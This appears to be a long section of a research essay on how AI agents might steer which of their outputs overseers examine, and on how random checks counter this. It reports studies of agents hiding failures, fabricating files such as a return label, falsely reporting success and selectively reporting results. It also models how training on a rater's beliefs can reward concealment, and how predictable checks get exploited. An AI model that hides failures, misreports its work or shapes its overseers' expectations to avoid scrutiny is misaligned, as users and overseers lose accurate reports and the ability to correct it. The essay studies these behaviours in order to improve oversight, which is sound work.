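### What the decisions reveal about attention

The coin-flip study is strong evidence that an agent can influence expert decisions, but it doesn't show that the agent changed which of its outputs the analysts examined, because the study didn't measure that. An analyst could have taken the agent's advice on crop yields after reading all of its code or nothing at all. Herdağdelen and colleagues also leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along.

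It does suggest one way this could happen. Once an analyst has agreed to measure yield per hectare, they have less reason to calculate yield per dollar, so they may never see that figure even if it would have alarmed them. The agent would have affected what could surprise them without hiding anything. However, nobody has shown that the analysts missed warning signs this way.

Persuasion can also work when the promoted option is worse. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues, in which 233 people rated options for everyday decisions before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers had a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option, such as a fitness product that locked the buyer into a subscription. These advisers raised the odds that people would prefer the inferior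 option by roughly five to eight times. Even so, 76% to 87% of their users called them helpful. This is evidence of successful deception, but the participants were choosing products and ways to handle personal problems, not deciding which parts of a system's work to inspect.

### Investigating an answer that is probably right

Expectations can also affect people who do look closely. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested whether this tendency weakens people's oversight of AI systems that know more than they do.

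In their main experiment, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each received 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the participants estimated how likely each one was before they saw the answer from the AI system, a 2023 version of GPT-4. They then read its explanation, researched the question online and gave a final estimate. Half of the participants also received questions from the same system to guide their research.

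In both groups, people on average became more confident in the system's answers after doing research meant to expose its mistakes, even when those answers were wrong. The guidance gave no overall advantage.

Confirmation bias is a likely cause, since the participants knew that the system was usually right and had already read its argument. A plausible wrong answer may also be easy to support with material found online, whatever the reader expects. The experiment can't fully separate these explanations because everyone saw the system's answer before starting their research. The participants had to consider every answer, so the experiment tests how people read answers, not how they choose which ones to examine. It also isn't evidence of deliberate steering, because nobody had arranged the system's answers to make the participants less careful.

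Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an encouraging 2022 result from Bowman and colleagues, who found that people who could question a language model did better on difficult questions than either the people or the model alone. In the transcripts for factual questions, people who got the right answer had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who got it wrong, so questioning the model at length did not seem to explain the improvement. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people simply gave their own answer when they knew it and accepted the model's when they didn't.

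This strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, without any checking. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the rest, getting about 48 right. The model gets 60% right on any set of questions. If the person answers the 30 they know and copies the model on the other 70, they get 30 + 42 = 72 right, but they catch the model's errors only where they already knew the answer. As the model improves, it will make fewer errors that the person can catch this way, and its remaining errors will tend to be ones the person can't recognise.

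In a smaller experiment with 192 people, an older model working alone got 75% of questions right, while people who could chat with it got 69%. Others who also saw the model's arguments for both possible answers got 73%, which was not significantly different from the model alone. The models in these experiments were much weaker than current ones, and more elaborate methods of oversight might do better. But people have more reason to expect a stronger model to be right, so the problem may persist as models improve.

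### Plans, explanations and confidence

Some developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed relied on an agent's plan instead of reading its code. This saves a lot of time if the agent follows the plan, but a plan doesn't specify most of the details.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an AI classifier to attribute the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions to the user or the AI. The classifier credited users with about 70% of planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. For example, a developer might approve a plan to move customer records to a new database, and the agent might move them but leave a temporary copy in a public folder. The plan was accurate, but a developer who checked only the plan would not find the copy.

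Even the 70% may overstate users' independence, because a classifier that reads a transcript can identify who made a decision more easily than who influenced it. In the coin-flip study, the analysts had the final say on every choice, but the agent's preference usually determined what they chose.

Explanations and signs of confidence can mislead in a similar way. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took a chatbot's fluency or citations as a sign that its answer was accurate. A language model can write equally fluently when it is wrong, so fluency is little help in deciding where to check. A statement of confidence is more useful if it tracks accuracy. Suppose an agent labels 20 of its 100 changes "uncertain", and ten of the 100 are faulty. A reviewer who reads only those 20 might find eight faults if the agent judges its own work well, but would find about two if the labels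 are unrelated to quality. The reviewer can't tell whether the labels are reliable without also checking some of the changes the agent was confident about.

People differ in how readily they hand over such judgements. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals used the same agent to complete a data-science hiring test while thinking aloud. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output, but finished less of the test.

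This seems to differ from the coin-flip study, where experience had no clear effect. One possible reason is that experts can recognise an invalid solution, but their expertise protects them less against a one-sided case for a defensible choice. However, the hiring-test study was small, and participants chose how much to delegate, so those who delegated most may have differed in other ways.

### Tools that point reviewers to particular code

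Some AI systems openly direct scrutiny because people have asked them to. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that even the company's non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. In response, staff have built tools that help them see what the agents are doing.

Maddila, Rashik and colleagues at Meta developed Spotlight, a tool that ranks the parts of a code change by how much they need human attention (*From Code Review to Code Critique*, 2026). A language model first flags possible problems with, for example, correctness, security or performance. In a second pass, the model checks each one, including whether the problem is real and whether a senior engineer would accept the comment. Spotlight then sorts the problems that pass by severity and shows the reviewer the top few, with a reason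 for each.

The researchers tested Spotlight on 298 code changes written with AI assistants. About 70% had a problem that a human reviewer had identified, and the rest had no outstanding comments. Spotlight scored 2.4 times as high as Meta's existing AI reviewer at judging whether a change needed a comment.

The test uses human comments as its standard, so Spotlight gets no credit for finding a fault that every reviewer missed. Flagging that fault would even count against the tool if the change was in the group without comments. Spotlight may therefore be good at sending people to the kinds of problem they already notice. That is useful when they are short of time, but it helps less with faults that look ordinary to them. Meta also reports that nobody has traced a defect to the changes that authors reviewed themselves with the new system, which is encouraging but covers only defects that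 someone has found.

Highlighting some parts of a code change may also make the rest seem safe. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professionals who read mammograms with and without software that helps detect cancers. The six most skilled readers missed more of the difficult cancers when they used the software. Perhaps they looked less carefully where it had marked nothing. The result concerns only six people and an older kind of software, but a developer who sees five highlighted passages in a 600-line change might make the same mistake.

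To find out, researchers would need to measure attention directly. They could hide the highlights on a random selection of changes, then record which files reviewers open and how long they spend on each part, or track reviewers' eyes, as other researchers have done with security screeners. If reviewers spent less time on code the tool hadn't marked when the highlights were visible, the tool would be drawing attention away from that code. Researchers could test an agent's summaries the same way, by giving reviewers the same code with different descriptions and comparing what they open.

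A reviewer who knows about these effects might still want the highlights, especially if the tool's developers also report how often it misses serious faults. But Spotlight's advice is less independent of the coding agent than it may appear. The tool reads a change's title and summary as well as its code, and the agent may have written all three. A summary that makes a change sound routine could influence the tool as well as the reviewer.

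Maddila and colleagues guard against part of this problem with a companion tool that looks for "drift", or differences between what a developer wanted and what the agent did. One model infers the developer's intentions from the conversation, the plan and other documents. Another describes the code without seeing the agent's summary, and the tool compares the two. This should expose a summary that leaves something out. But the agent's own replies and plans still affect the inferred intentions. If the agent adds "simplify the login code" to its plan and the developer doesn't object, the tool might treat the removal of a login check as part of the request.

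## Why training could teach an AI system to do this, and what has been observed

An agent's record and its account of its work can both affect what people expect, even if the agent has no tendency to exploit this. The argument's third premise is the stronger claim that a system can come to influence its overseers' expectations in ways that draw scrutiny away from some of its outputs. Training is a plausible cause because it strengthens whatever behavior earns reward, and some of that reward comes from people who see only part of the work.

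### Rewarding what the rater believes

A rater judges an agent's work by what they believe the agent did. If a success and a failure leave identical logs, the rater has no basis for scoring them differently. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) modeled this problem mathematically for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

In the model, the return *G* is the total value of what actually happened during a task. The rater sees only some observations, such as a log, and estimates how likely each possible course of events is. The return as the rater perceives it is the average over those possibilities:

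perceived return = Σ B(s|o) × G(s).

Here *o* is what the rater saw, *s* is a course of events that could have produced it, and B(s|o) is the probability the rater gives to *s*. Lang and colleagues show that if each course of events always produces the same observations, standard training with unlimited feedback favours the behaviour with the highest average perceived return, even if another behaviour has a higher true return.

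They define two ways for training to go wrong. In deceptive inflation, the system earns a higher perceived return and makes the rater overestimate its work more than the best behaviour would. In overjustification, the system makes the rater underestimate its work less than the best behaviour would, but does worse work as a result. They compare this to a student who spends a whole meeting with an adviser going over last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps. They prove that if training picks a behaviour that isn't truly the best, and would not have picked the best one, the result must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

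### A failed installation

In one of their examples, an agent installs a graphics driver and then tries to install CUDA, software that lets programs use a graphics card for calculation. Installing the driver earns 1 point, and installing CUDA earns another 10. A failed CUDA installation loses 5 points, and hiding the failure loses a further *r* points because the user dislikes having it hidden. Suppose *r* is 5 and the CUDA installation succeeds 80% of the time.

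If the log mentions only the driver, the rater can't tell whether the agent stopped there, which is worth 1 point, or hid a failed installation, which is worth 1 − 5 − 5 = −9. A rater who thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure perceives a return of

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−9) = −1.

An openly logged failure is worth −4. The rater therefore prefers the hidden failure, although it is 5 points worse.

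| Behaviour | True average return | Perceived return if the rater's suspicion is 20% | Perceived return if it is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install CUDA and log any failure | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Install CUDA and hide any failure | 7.0 | 8.6 | 7.8 |

Training would favour hiding failures in the first case and logging them in the second. In general, hiding failures earns more reward when the rater's suspicion is below 5/(5 + *r*), which is 50% here. The agent can learn to hide them from that reward alone, without knowing anything about the rater.

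Greater suspicion can cause a different problem, called overjustification. If the installation succeeds only 30% of the time, the agent should stop after the driver, which is worth 1 point compared with an average of 0.5 for trying to install CUDA. But a rater with 60% suspicion would think that the agent had probably hidden a failure, and would perceive a return of −5. Training would then favour trying an installation that will probably fail, because the rater can see from the log that the agent has hidden nothing.

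Lang and colleagues assume the rater has no memory, so suspicion stays fixed. Real overseers tend to become less suspicious after a run of good work. If suspicion fell from 60% to 20%, training that had favoured open logging would start to favour hiding failures. They also assume the rater looks at every log, so their model doesn't cover the choice of which outputs to open. But an output that nobody opens would be an extreme case, because the overseer judges it almost entirely by what they already expect.

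If the rater knows exactly how the agent behaves and reasons perfectly about it, the perceived and true returns are equal on average. The failure therefore depends on the fourth premise as well as the third, because a rater who fully corrected for hidden failures would give the agent no reason to hide them.

### When a helpful assistant shows people less

An agent that restricts what people see may still be trying to help them. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) examines whether an assistant with the same goals as the person it works for would ever choose an action that gives the person less information than another action with otherwise identical effects.

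An assistant that is trying to help may sometimes hide information. In one example, a person wants to install a program and has a list of versions to choose from, but only the assistant can see which ones will work. The assistant can remove versions from the list but can't send a message, so its best policy is to hide the ones that won't work. Emmons and colleagues prove that this reason for hiding information disappears if the assistant can communicate freely, although they note that real communication takes time and people can misunderstand it.

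Human error can be another reason. Suppose a person must choose between two settings for a command. The better one is worth either 1 point or 7, with equal probability, and the worse one is worth nothing. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary identifies only the better setting. In the model, people make more mistakes when they think less is at stake. With one choice of error rate, people who read the manual choose correctly 73% of the time when the better setting is worth 1 point and 99.9% of the time when it is worth 7. People who read the summary don't know whether it is worth 1 or 7, so they choose correctly 98% of the time in both cases. They average 3.93 points, compared with 3.86 for people who read the manual.

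The assistant may also disguise the available options to learn what the person prefers. But if it knows nothing that the person doesn't, and the person always responds in the best possible way, it never needs to withhold information to get the best result. In one example without private information, the best assistant turns on logging that was off by default, which exposes its own failures.

Showing an overseer less is weak evidence that an agent is avoiding scrutiny. A stronger sign is that the overseer wouldn't endorse the agent's rule for leaving things out. A person who knows that an assistant removes only versions that won't work can learn something from the shortened list, but a developer can't do the same with an agent's summary that omits a change to the login system without knowing why it was left out.

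### How tired approval could reinforce itself

Mitchell and colleagues propose a feedback loop that would connect this theory to everyday oversight. A tired overseer quickly approves work if the explanation sounds fluent. If developers treat that approval as evidence of success and train on it, the system may learn to produce confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. These could make the next overseer less careful, leading to more quick approvals.

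Suppose 10% of an agent's changes are faulty and reviewers approve all the sound ones. Tired reviewers reject 60% of the faulty changes that come with a plain report, but only 30% of those with a reassuring one. They approve 94% of changes with plain reports and 97% of those with reassuring reports. Training on these approvals would favour reassurance even though the work is equally good. If reviewers instead rejected 90% of faulty changes regardless of the report, they would approve 91% of all changes, and reassuring reports would not raise the approval rate.

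Testers in Anthropic's permission study blocked fewer dangerous commands after many harmless ones, which is some evidence for the first step. But nobody has demonstrated the whole loop. It requires developers to train on careless approvals, and Mitchell and colleagues note a shift towards feedback from AI systems instead of people. That shift could weaken the loop, but it also removes a chance for people to correct the system.

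They also suggest that an agent able to predict what an overseer won't inspect could adapt its behaviour accordingly. This would be the intentional form of the third premise, but they don't test it.

### An early experiment and its critics

A false report can be an error if the agent had no reason to doubt what it wrote, but it is misreporting if it conflicts with what the agent had already observed. Neither kind of false report shows that the agent's conduct depends on what the overseer will check. To show that, researchers would have to change the checks and see whether the agent's conduct changes too.

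In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training makes models better at convincing people without making them more accurate. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups saw outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which.

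Human approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the experiment, but correctness barely changed. In one version of the question-answering task, evaluators accepted 65% of wrong answers after training, up from 41% before. In programming, the share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18 points.

The programming experiment came closest to testing whether a model's behavior depends on how it is checked. In a pilot study, evaluators had written only two or three simple tests for each program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. After training, some of its incorrect programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. This suggests that a model can adapt to a weak check during training, but the researchers had built the weakness into the reward. They also didn't compare the results with training under different checks, or measure whether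 anyone chose to examine less.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed Wen and colleagues' code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of what they found. The bugs had made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll corrected these problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. The mechanism may still be real, since they repeated only one experiment, but Wen and colleagues' figures aren't reliable evidence of it.

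### Agents that report success after failing

There is better evidence that agents misreport their work. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models 200 tasks that the agents could not complete as asked. When the file-reading tool was broken, agents answered without mentioning the problem 62.5% of the time on average. When they had to download a document that didn't exist, they created a fake and passed it off as the real one in 45% of cases.

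Some of this was clearly misreporting. In one case the agent gave the user a specific dose for a drug, although the log recorded that it had found none. In other cases the agent may have lost track of an earlier failure or had no obvious place to report it. Many of the file-reading tasks required a fixed answer format, such as a choice from a list. When Guo and colleagues removed this requirement for three models, the share of unreported failures fell from 88–95% to 48–73%. This suggests that pressure to finish the task in the expected form explains much of the behaviour. The study did not vary what the user would check, so it provides no evidence that the agents were responding to that.

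*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on 477 everyday computing tasks, such as organising email and returning purchases. Each task included a source of pressure, such as an order from an apparent authority, a corrupted file or a limit on searches. An AI judge compared the agent's reports with a record of what the agent had seen and done. The judge did not count honest failures or disclosed problems as deception.

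| Model | Released | Share of judged runs with a deceptive report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | September 2026 | 2.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | 6.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 12.7% |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX | September 2026 | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 15.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | 16.5% |
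| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 24.8% |

In one task, the agent had to forward a return label to the user's friend, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent said it couldn't read the attachment. Another wrote its own "return label" file, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent scored higher on task completion. Training on that score would reward the false report more than the honest one, much as in Lang and colleagues' model.

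The judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was also one of the tested models, and it labelled conduct, not intent. Zhang and colleagues made a version of every task without the pressure, but they don't give the rates for those versions in their main results, so we can't tell how much the pressure contributed. Most of the deceptive reports made false statements instead of leaving something out. A false claim of success could discourage a user from looking further, but the study had no human overseers, so it couldn't test this.

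### Real numbers in the wrong place

Error and misreporting can be hard to tell apart in research papers written by agents. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote papers on 15 open research problems. An AI judge had passed only 21 of the 135 papers for integrity. To find out what was wrong with the rest, the researchers traced a sample of the reported numbers back to the agents' files.

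They found 53 results without proper support. Of these, 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and six were missing from the files altogether. One recurring mistake was reporting the result of a single run as the average of several. This looks more like careless record-keeping than invention, but a misplaced number can also make work look better than it is. Honest mix-ups should make the work look worse about as often as they make it look better, so it would be useful to count how many did each.

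Alfaqeeh and colleagues also describe InnovationEval, a 2026 case study by Owen that points more clearly to misreporting. Agents ran many nearly identical experiments, submitted the best result for each dataset, and disclosed this only in passing or not at all. Their transcripts showed they were aware of the practice. Little of the claimed improvement remained after Owen removed the selection that went beyond the task's rules.

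Another result in *Beyond fabrication* looks more like conduct that depends on what gets checked. The official judge considered only two or three questions about numbers per paper, and these concerned headline results. Claude Opus 5.5 failed 14% of these questions. But when the researchers traced all the numbers in its papers with a separate program, they could confirm only 14% of the numbers. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which the judge gave a similar integrity score, they could confirm 63%.

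An agent that took care only where it expected a check would produce this pattern, but so would one that took more care over its main results. The program also misses about two-thirds of the numbers that people can trace, so many of the unconfirmed numbers may be correct. Alfaqeeh and colleagues treat the difference as a hypothesis for further study. To test it, someone could tell the agent that the judge would check minor results instead, and see whether it became more careful with those.

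### Honesty training and better models

Training can also teach a system to report its failures. A developer can show the grader both the agent's report and the full record, and penalise any conflict between the two. In the installation example, penalties for hidden failures also reduce the suspicion needed to keep the agent honest. If hiding a failure loses the agent 45 points instead of 5, hiding no longer benefits it once the rater's suspicion passes 10%.

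Some results suggest that such efforts help. In Guo and colleagues' study, GPT-5 always reported that it could not find the nonexistent document, whereas the 11 models on average failed to report this 61% of the time. Guo and colleagues think GPT-5 did better probably because OpenAI had trained it specifically to be less deceptive. But it still failed to mention the broken file reader 62.5% of the time. Telling three models to report problems and avoid guessing also reduced their rate of unreported failures, from 64–83% to 25–50%.

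Newer models can do much better. GPT-6 Astra gave deceptive reports about a ninth as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, released two months earlier, and the judge found none from Claude Opus 5, so it is hard to argue that training inevitably produces misleading reports. More capable agents should also have fewer failures to hide. But progress is uneven. Gemini 3.8 Flash, released the same month as GPT-6 Astra, had a deceptive report rate of 16.5%.

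Good results in everyday tasks may not carry over to other work. None of the 15 research papers by Claude Opus 5 passed the integrity check in the benchmark that Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied. The check counted mismatches whether or not the agent knew about them, so this result is compatible with the good results in everyday tasks. Still, an honest mistake can do as much harm as a concealed one if nobody opens the output.

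Models may also behave better because they recognise a test. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), notes that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. But this ability alone doesn't show that models use it to influence what people examine.

Honesty training also mainly targets false or misleading reports of what happened. It might do little about accurate descriptions that make a change sound ordinary, such as "routine tidying". So evidence that agents have become more honest weakens the third premise most when expectation management relies on lies.

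### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to show a model making its work less surprising to an overseer in order to avoid scrutiny, although it would be easy to miss one in such a fast-growing field. The studies of misleading reports didn't measure what overseers chose to examine, and studies of human attention have usually kept the system's behaviour fixed.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) shows how researchers could measure the way people check an agent's work. Thirty-six people completed programming tasks with an agent whose work was correct, visibly broken or silently defective. The researchers recorded where participants looked, what they did and how confident they felt. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed the silent defects. Some made only general checks that could not have revealed the problem, and others saw evidence of a defect but misread it.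 The agent did not adapt its work to what participants were likely to check, so the missing experiment on expectation management would need an agent that could.

Researchers could give an agent a batch of coding tasks, some of them impossible to complete fully, and ask it to describe each change in one sentence. They would randomly tell the agent either that reviewers would open the changes whose descriptions sounded unusual or that reviewers would open changes chosen by lottery. Everything else would stay the same. The researchers would then check every change to find out which were faulty.

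Suppose the agent called 40% of its faulty changes "routine" when it expected reviewers to choose changes by lottery, but 70% when it expected them to look for unusual ones. If it described its sound changes the same way in both cases, this would be strong evidence that it was acting on what reviewers would find surprising. If it described all its changes more calmly in the second case, it might only be adapting its style to its readers.

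The researchers would then show human reviewers the same changes, with descriptions from one of the two conditions. Before opening any of the changes, the reviewers would estimate how likely each one was to contain a fault. If the descriptions written for reviewers who look for the unusual lowered these estimates and led people to open fewer of the faulty changes, the experiment would show both parts of expectation management.

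A separate version could test whether training creates the habit without any planning. Researchers would train two copies of a model on the same tasks and reward each copy based on whether reviewers found a fault. Reviewers would open the changes that surprised them for the first copy, and the same number of changes at random for the second. If the first copy then described its faulty work on new tasks as more routine than the second copy did, even without being told how reviewers would choose, the difference would have come from training. If several capable models showed no such difference, that would be good evidence against the third premise for systems trained in this way.

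## Choosing what to check by chance

The argument's fourth premise is that overseers do not correct for a system's influence on their expectations. A wary overseer could try to correct for it by giving less weight to the system's reassurances. This helps, but the overseer still would not know which of the system's outputs are faulty.

### How far doubt helps

Suppose an agent labels every change "routine", and 2% of its changes are faulty. A trusting developer is reassured by the label and estimates the chance of a fault at 0.5%. A wary developer ignores the label because every change has it, and goes back to 2%. That estimate is correct on average, but the wary developer still can't tell which changes to check to find the roughly 20 faulty ones in a batch of 1,000.

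A good record is harder to dismiss than a label because it consists of real work. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models people who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives they don't know. Only actions can show reliability in these models, so that person can benefit from building a reputation by giving accurate information or doing useful work. Sobel also describes when that person benefits from exploiting the reputation.

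Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent is a patient saboteur, which will do sound work until it can reach something valuable. After 500 sound changes to spelling and page layout, the chance is still 10%, because a reliable agent would have produced the same record. The record is therefore very weak evidence about the agent's first change to the payment system, and a wary overseer should discount it most when the stakes rise. Applied strictly, this reasoning would stop anyone from trusting any agent with important work, and in practice most people settle for something less strict.

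Investors have had decades to learn to discount company guidance, but it isn't clear that they do. In Bartov and colleagues' sample, investors rewarded companies for beating forecasts that analysts had often lowered. This may have been sensible, since those companies also did better the following year.

### An inspection game

An overseer can also choose what to check at random, so that no label or record affects the choice. Game theorists use a simple model called an inspection game to work out how much checking is needed.

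Suppose a check takes the overseer 1 unit of effort and a missed fault does harm equivalent to 50 units, so that checking is worthwhile only if the chance of a fault is above 2%. A system could then avoid checks by keeping the overseer's estimate of that chance below 2%, without having to look perfect.

Now suppose the system can commit a violation, such as passing off unfinished work as complete. It gains 1 if nobody checks and loses 9 if the overseer catches it, while honest work earns it nothing extra. If the overseer checks a random share *c* of outputs, the average payoff from a violation is

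(1 − *c*) × 1 − *c* × 9 = 1 − 10*c*.

This is zero when *c* is 10%. At any higher rate, violations lose on average, however ordinary they look. More generally, the check rate has to reach

gain / (gain + loss).

If the overseer and the system keep adjusting to each other, no fixed habit lasts. If the overseer never checks, the system violates constantly, and checking everything becomes worthwhile. The system then stops violating, and the checks seem pointless again. The only stable outcome is for the overseer to check a random 10% of outputs and the system to violate 2% of the time, because then neither gains by changing.

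This outcome is no better for the overseer than checking everything, since with violations at 2% the average cost is still 1 unit per output. A harsher penalty would lower the share of outputs the overseer needs to check, but the violation rate would stay at 2% because it depends on the overseer's own costs.

The overseer does much better by committing in advance to check a random 11% of outputs, whatever they look like. A system that responds to incentives then has no reason to violate, and the overseer spends only 110 units. But the commitment is hard to keep, because if it works, every check finds no violations and looks like wasted effort. A busy team would be tempted to drop the random checks first. Software could guard against this by blocking a release until someone has reviewed the randomly selected changes.

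### What a penalty could mean for an AI system

The inspection game assumes that the system has something to lose. During training, that can be reward. If honest work earns 0, an undetected shortcut earns 1 and a detected one earns −9, random checks on more than 10% of outputs make honest work earn more on average. Training would then tend to favour honest work, even if the system never represented the check rate or thought about its overseers.

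A developer can also set the penalty as high as they like. With a loss of 99 instead of 9, the necessary check rate falls to 1%. But the system would then receive the penalty only about once in every hundred violations, so it might be slow to learn to avoid them. The penalty also applies only to faults that reviewers recognise, so training could favour shortcuts that are harder to spot over taking no shortcuts.

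If people find a violation after the system is in use, they may undo the change, withdraw the agent's permissions or replace the model. These steps limit the damage regardless of how the system works. They deter violations only if the system takes them into account, or if training has already taught it habits that fit them.

Penalties can also apply to the people who direct an agent. In Bodkin and colleagues' proposal, a failed comprehension audit pauses any release that depends on the audited work. Repeated failures suspend the team's authority to release anything and require it to withdraw affected releases. Failures should not count against employees in their performance reviews, so that they have less reason to bluff. These penalties could persuade a company to supervise its agents more closely, even if the agents are indifferent to punishment.

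### How many random checks it takes

Random checks can find faults even if they deter nothing. If a share *q* of outputs is faulty and the overseer opens *n* at random, the chance of opening at least one faulty output is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

Each output has a probability of 1 − *q* of being sound, so (1 − *q*)^*n* is the probability that all *n* are sound. Bodkin and colleagues use this reasoning to work out how many comprehension audits it would take to find at least one failure:

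| Share of work that would fail an audit | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The numbers hold if auditors choose the work at random, failures are independent and auditors recognise the failures they see. The planned trial of 22 audits would have about a 90% chance of finding a failure if a tenth of the work would fail, but only about 68% if a twentieth would. Ninety audits at 45 hours each would take more than 4,000 hours. Bodkin and colleagues therefore advise auditors to rely more on signs of risk when failures are rare.

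In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, 20 of them faulty, an overseer who opens 50 at random has about a 64% chance of finding at least one fault. If only one output is faulty, the chance is 5%. Unlike with surprise-triggered review, this chance doesn't fall when the fault blends in well, but it is too low to rely on for catching a change that could wipe out a customer database.

Random checks are better for measuring how often the agent goes wrong, which overseers can't tell from surprise alone. Over ten batches, 500 random checks would find about ten faults if the fault rate were still 2%, but only about one if it had fallen to 0.2%.

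If 50 random checks find no faults, the overseer can be fairly confident that the fault rate is below 6%, because at that rate or higher, 50 checks would find a fault at least about 95% of the time. This assurance is modest, but it does not depend on anything the agent has said about its work.

### Weighting by stakes

An overseer can choose outputs at random and still make some more likely to be checked than others. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 outputs affect the login system or customer data. The overseer might check 30 of these at random, and 20 of the other 950. Each sensitive output then has a 60% chance of inspection, up from 5% if the overseer had picked 50 at random from all 1,000. Each of the others has a chance of about 2%.

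The overseer should sort the outputs by facts the agent can't easily disguise, such as which files it changed and which permissions it used. If the overseer sorted by the agent's own label, calling a change "routine" would cut its chance of inspection from 60% to 2%. Ordinary outputs also need some chance of inspection, or a system could exploit the lack of checks, as managers did in Bowlin's auditing game.

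Weighting makes the results slightly harder to interpret. Each fault found in the sensitive sample represents about 1.7 faults in its group, because the overseer opened 30 of 50. Each fault found in the ordinary sample represents 47.5. If the overseer finds three sensitive faults and one ordinary one, the best estimate is about 5 sensitive faults and 47 or 48 ordinary ones in total. The ordinary figure is very uncertain because it is based on a single fault.

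### Mixing random and targeted checks

Replacing some surprise-based checks with random ones finds fewer faults when surprise is a good guide to where the faults are. In the favourable version of the earlier example, the 50 most surprising outputs contained 15 of the 20 faults. If those 15 are spread evenly through the list, an overseer who opens the top 40 and picks the other ten at random will find about 12 faults per batch, about three fewer than by opening the top 50.

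If the faults have stopped looking strange, ten random checks have only about an 18% chance of finding one in any given batch. Over ten batches, the chance rises to about 87%. The random checks therefore serve mainly to warn the overseer when surprise has become a poor guide to where the faults are. If they repeatedly find faults in outputs the overseer would not otherwise have opened, the overseer can change how they choose the other 40.

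Bodkin and colleagues recommend a similar mixture for comprehension audits. Auditors would have considerable freedom to choose work that is important or novel, or that seems to have had little human review. They would also choose some work at random, possibly by sampling within each part of the organisation.

Under the proposal, auditors who have studied a piece of work can normally decide not to audit it if they write down why, but they can't do this with work chosen at random. Without that exception, a team with tidy documents could still persuade the auditors to skip the audit after its work was drawn. The team wouldn't know about the audit until the auditors had prepared, and the meeting would follow too soon for anyone to learn what they should already have understood.

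### When people know the schedule

Tax authorities audit some returns at random, partly to learn how much evasion their targeted audits miss. Financial auditors must make some of their checks unpredictable, because managers who know the usual routine can work around it. An auditor might test a small account they would normally skip, or visit a warehouse unannounced.

Air pollution monitoring shows what can happen when checks are predictable. Many US sites measure fine particles only one day in six, because daily monitoring costs about twice as much. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the dates in advance. A six-day cycle is easier to run than a random schedule, and because it covers every day of the week, it gives a fair sample if nobody reacts to it.

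Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, tested whether people did react by comparing satellite data from monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 sites between 2001 and 2013. Particle pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's pollution in the previous month had been above the annual legal limit, and it disappeared when pollution had been far below the limit.

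Other comparisons make coincidence unlikely. Zou found no gap around sites that measured pollution every day, or around monitors that followed the six-day cycle but measured pollutants with no legal limit. When a one-in-six-day site closed, its gap disappeared. Pollution rose on the days the site would have been running, which suggests that people had been cutting pollution on those days rather than shifting it to other days.

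Local governments may have helped. On days when monitoring was due, they were about 10% more likely to issue a public warning asking residents to drive less and save energy. A known schedule was enough for this, and nobody had to change what the regulator expected, so it was not expectation management. A coding agent could exploit a similar pattern if it learned, for example, that reviewers read every tenth change or only those submitted on weekdays.

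The problem also came up in the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025), which found that about 36% of the sites that did not run daily had worse air, on average, on their days off. The office said that this did not show malicious behaviour at any particular site. But when it accounted for the gap, 18% of the sites with worse air on their days off had results that no longer showed their area meeting the standards.

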